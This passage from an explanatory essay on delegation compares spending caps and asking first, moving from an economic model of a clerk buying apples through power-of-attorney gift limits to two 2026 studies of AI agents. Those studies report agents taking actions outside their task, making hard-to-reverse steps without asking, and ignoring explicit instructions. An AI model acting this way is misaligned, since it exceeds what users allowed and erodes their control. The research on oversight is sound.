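| No cap | 0.040 | 200 apples |
| Always buy 500 apples | 0.083 | 289 apples |

The closer the clerk's wishes are to the owner's, the looser the cap should be. When *b* is 0.05, the best cap is 950 apples, and a clerk with no bias needs no cap. When *b* is 0.5 or more, the best cap is 500. The clerk then always buys exactly 500, so the owner gains nothing from what the clerk knows.

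Setting the cap too low raises the expected loss more than setting it too high. If *b* is really 0.2 but the owner sets the cap at 600 apples, the expected loss rises to 0.040, the same as with no cap. If she sets it at 1,000, the loss is about 0.035. An owner who isn't sure how biased her clerk is should therefore choose the higher of two plausible caps.

Asking first works surprisingly badly in this model. If the clerk reports what the stall needs and the owner then decides, the clerk has a reason to exaggerate, and the owner knows it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that such reports can convey only rough information. With *b* at 0.2, the clerk can credibly tell the owner only whether the stall needs more or less than 100 apples, and the owner then orders 550 or 50, respectively. The expected loss is about 0.061, which is worse than letting the clerk buy whatever she likes.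 Wouter Dessein developed this comparison in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) and found that a principal usually does better to hand over the decision when the agent's bias is small.

This result depends on the model's assumption that the clerk knows the right amount and the owner doesn't. In our earlier example, the grocer knows whether 1,600 apples would be acceptable, so it works well for the clerk to call and ask. Asking is useful for finding out what the grantor wants, but less useful for deciding what the situation needs if the agent has a reason to slant the facts.

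The model also leaves out the most common kind of overreach, the honest mistake. Its clerk knows exactly how many apples the stall needs and buys too many because she wants to. DeMott remarks that agents who overstep are often "simply mistaken", like a clerk who means to buy what the grocer wants but misjudges it. A cap still stops the worst of that clerk's mistakes, such as adding a zero to the order, but *b* doesn't help the grocer set the cap.

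### Default limits on gifts

Some grantors can no longer answer questions. People often sign a power of attorney, a document that lets someone else manage their money or affairs, so that a relative can take over if dementia or an injury leaves them unable to decide for themselves. The relative then can't ask whether the grantor would mind a large gift to the grandchildren, so lawmakers have set limits that apply when the grantor hasn't set any.

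In the United States, more than half the states have adopted the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law from 2006. Under it, a grantor who lets her agent do everything she could do herself hasn't let the agent give her property away. She has to grant that power expressly. Even if she does, but says nothing about amounts, the agent may give each recipient no more in a year than the federal gift tax exclusion, which is $19,000 in 2026. (The figure doubles if the grantor's spouse agrees to treat the gift as coming from both of them.)

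The cap applies to each recipient, so an agent could give ten nieces a total of $190,000 a year without breaking it. A second rule limits such giving by requiring that a gift be consistent with what the agent knows of the grantor's objectives, or with her best interest if the agent doesn't know them. Relevant facts include the size of her estate, her future needs and whether she used to make such gifts. A woman with $300,000 and nursing home bills to pay would probably not want to give away $190,000 in a year, even if each gift were within the cap.

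England and Wales limit the size of gifts by a standard of reasonableness, whereas the American law uses a number. Under section 12 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005, someone who holds a lasting power of attorney over property may make gifts only to the grantor's family and connections on customary occasions, such as birthdays and weddings, or to charities that the grantor supported or might have supported. The value of each gift must be "not unreasonable" in the circumstances, particularly the size of the estate. The grantor can tighten these limits in the document but can't loosen them. For anything larger, the attorney must apply to the Court of Protection.

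That standard suits rich and poor estates alike, but a nephew can't work out from it how much he may spend on a wedding present. Senior Judge Denzil Lush supplied some figures in *Re GM* (2013). The court had appointed two deputies to manage the affairs of an elderly woman called GM, and they had similar powers to make gifts. They gave away about £231,000 of her money, much of it to themselves, and claimed about £47,000 more in expenses. Their purchases included designer handbags and watches. They asked the court to approve what they had done only afterward. Lush approved about £73,000 of the total and refused the remaining £204,000.

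He also described gifts too small to need the court's approval. They follow two tax exemptions, one of £3,000 a year and one of £250 per person for up to about ten people, for a total of £5,500. The exception applies only if the person's estate is above the inheritance tax threshold, then £325,000, and the person has less than five years to live. The person must also be able to afford the gifts after paying for care, and there must be no evidence that they would object. The deputies' gifts came to about 42 times the yearly figure, so they were clearly excessive even without a precise cap. The £5,500 figure is more useful to honest relatives, who can now give modest presents without paying for an application.

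The English system combines a cap with asking first. An agent can make small gifts without asking, and can ask a court about large ones even though the grantor can't reply. A court application costs far more than a telephone call, so by the cost rule it makes sense to allow more without asking than a grantor who could answer the telephone would.

### What people do when software asks

Users of AI agents face the same choice between answering questions and setting limits. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested both with 113 Americans who didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as replying to a dinner invitation and booking a ride to the airport. The assigned tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven were unnecessary for the tasks and counted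 as overreach: calling the airport, buying $12 travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass, deleting an old timesheet, announcing the trip publicly, reading the user's bank transactions, and reading the user's private messages.

Some participants had to allow or deny every action. For others, a language model had reviewed the actions beforehand. It let eight go ahead and referred ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. A third group wrote their own rules before the day began. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and looking at private information.

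| | Approve every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach actions approved when the assistant asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average number of questions | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote their own rules stopped the least overreach, but the rules themselves did little harm. Of the 148 overreach actions that went through in this group, only 15 did so under an "allow" rule. The participants approved the other 133 one at a time. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they had mostly left decisions for later instead of fixing limits in advance, and they said yes to most of the questions that followed.

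This happened even where a firm rule would have blocked only overreach. Both actions that involved private information were overreach, yet only 10 of the 35 chose "never" for that category, while 23 chose "ask". They couldn't know in advance what would come up, and "never" does carry a risk, since such rules blocked 11 actions that the tasks required across the other categories.

An approval isn't necessarily a mistake, though Yan treats the lower blocking rate as weaker protection. All 31 people in the rules group who saw the request to call the airport agreed to it, as did 30 of the 34 who approved every action. Most of them probably thought it was a good idea. When a grantor knowingly agrees to an act beforehand, the act is within her permission, whatever the original task was. The participants' earlier answers are better evidence of careless approval. In 56 cases, participants had to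 decide on the kind of action they had said before the task that the assistant should never take, and in 24 of those cases they approved it. If all 24 were mistakes, *q* would be about 43%, and the call about the $800 apples would save about $37 instead of $64, which is still well above its $10 cost.

It isn't clear why the third group approved so much. People who chose "never" for some category didn't see those requests, which removes some likely refusals from the count. But this can't be the whole explanation, because 60% of all overreach in that group went ahead, compared with 40% among people who had to approve each action. Writing the rules may have made people feel they had already been careful. The groups were small and the money was imaginary. Only the difference between the rules group and the group that had to approve each action remained statistically significant after Yan corrected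 for multiple comparisons. Yan also added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended, although the result was similar without them.

The experiment didn't test caps on amounts. Yan suggests that narrower rules, such as ones based on the amount or the recipient, might be easier to settle in advance. A dollar limit wouldn't be enough for the day's purchases, because the ride to the airport, which the user had asked for, cost $35, and any cap high enough to allow it would also allow the insurance and the lounge pass.

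### What users complain about

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied problems people had with agents in real use. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, mostly about coding agents, and used a language model to find 6,623 descriptions of an agent handling a task in a way its user didn't expect. They sorted these into 23 categories. Actions outside the task accounted for 7.5% of the descriptions, serious or hard-to-reverse steps taken without asking for 4.2%, and needless questions for only 1.2%.

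These figures are shares of complaints. Nobody counted the tasks that went well, so 7.5% is not the rate at which agents go beyond their task. The figures also don't show that agents ask too little more often than they ask too much, because people are more likely to post about a deleted folder than about an unnecessary pop-up. When Mittal and colleagues showed 73 experienced users a set of scenarios and asked which failures they had encountered, the resulting ranking was unrelated to the ranking on Reddit.

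The same 73 people rated the seriousness of different failures on a scale from 1 to 5. Needless questions scored 1.93, among the lowest of any failure. They rated acting without asking as more serious and harder to notice than the average failure. This is some evidence for asking when in doubt, at least if agents ask about as often as they do now. It doesn't show that users would tolerate an agent that asked about everything, and they might well rate needless questions as more serious if they got thirty a day.

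Caps would help with a different and larger set of complaints. Agents that kept running without making progress accounted for 15.4% of the descriptions, and agents that used far more time or money than a task deserved made up another 9.1%. A limit on spending or running time would stop the worst of these whether or not the agent noticed the problem. One participant now sets explicit time and iteration limits and also requires approval before the agent expands a task. But such limits have to be enforced by more than a written instruction, because an agent could ignore it. Agents that ignored an explicit instruction were the second-largest category, at 13.0%.

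### Cases that neither answer covers

An agent asks only if she sees a reason to ask. The assistant who renewed the software subscriptions thought he was paying last year's price. If he put the chance of a problem at 0.1% and the possible loss at $5,000, his expected loss was $5, too little to justify a $10 call. The rule would have worked if his estimate had been right, but the most expensive mistakes often start with an estimate that is confident and wrong.

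A cap has a similar gap on the grantor's side, because it restricts only what she thought to restrict. Suppose the grocer says "no more than 300 apples", and the clerk signs a contract to buy 300 apples every week for five years. No delivery breaks the limit. The grocer could also forbid long contracts, but she would think to do so only after learning that clerks might sign them. A cap can also block a purchase she would have wanted, as when a school unexpectedly orders 800 apples. A cap therefore works better if the clerk can call her in such cases.

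A cap can also change what the agent thinks is normal. Without one, the clerk has only the usual stock of 200 to go by and might stop at 250. If the grocer says "no more than 800", the clerk may reasonably conclude that 700 is fine. The grocer meant to rule out a disaster, but can now expect nearly three times as many apples. Even in the economists' model, where the clerk misunderstands nothing, the clerk buys exactly 800 apples on 40% of days, and on half of those days the stall needs fewer.

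Government departments behave similarly when they lose any money they haven't spent by the end of the year. Jeffrey Liebman and Neale Mahoney, in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (2017), found that US federal spending on contracts in the last week of the fiscal year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year, and that IT projects begun that week were of lower quality. The clerk doesn't lose her allowance by leaving some of it unspent, so the effect should be weaker for her. The grocer can weaken it further by giving two numbers, as in "Get about 200, and call me before you go over 400," so that the clerk knows both what is normal and when to stop and ask.
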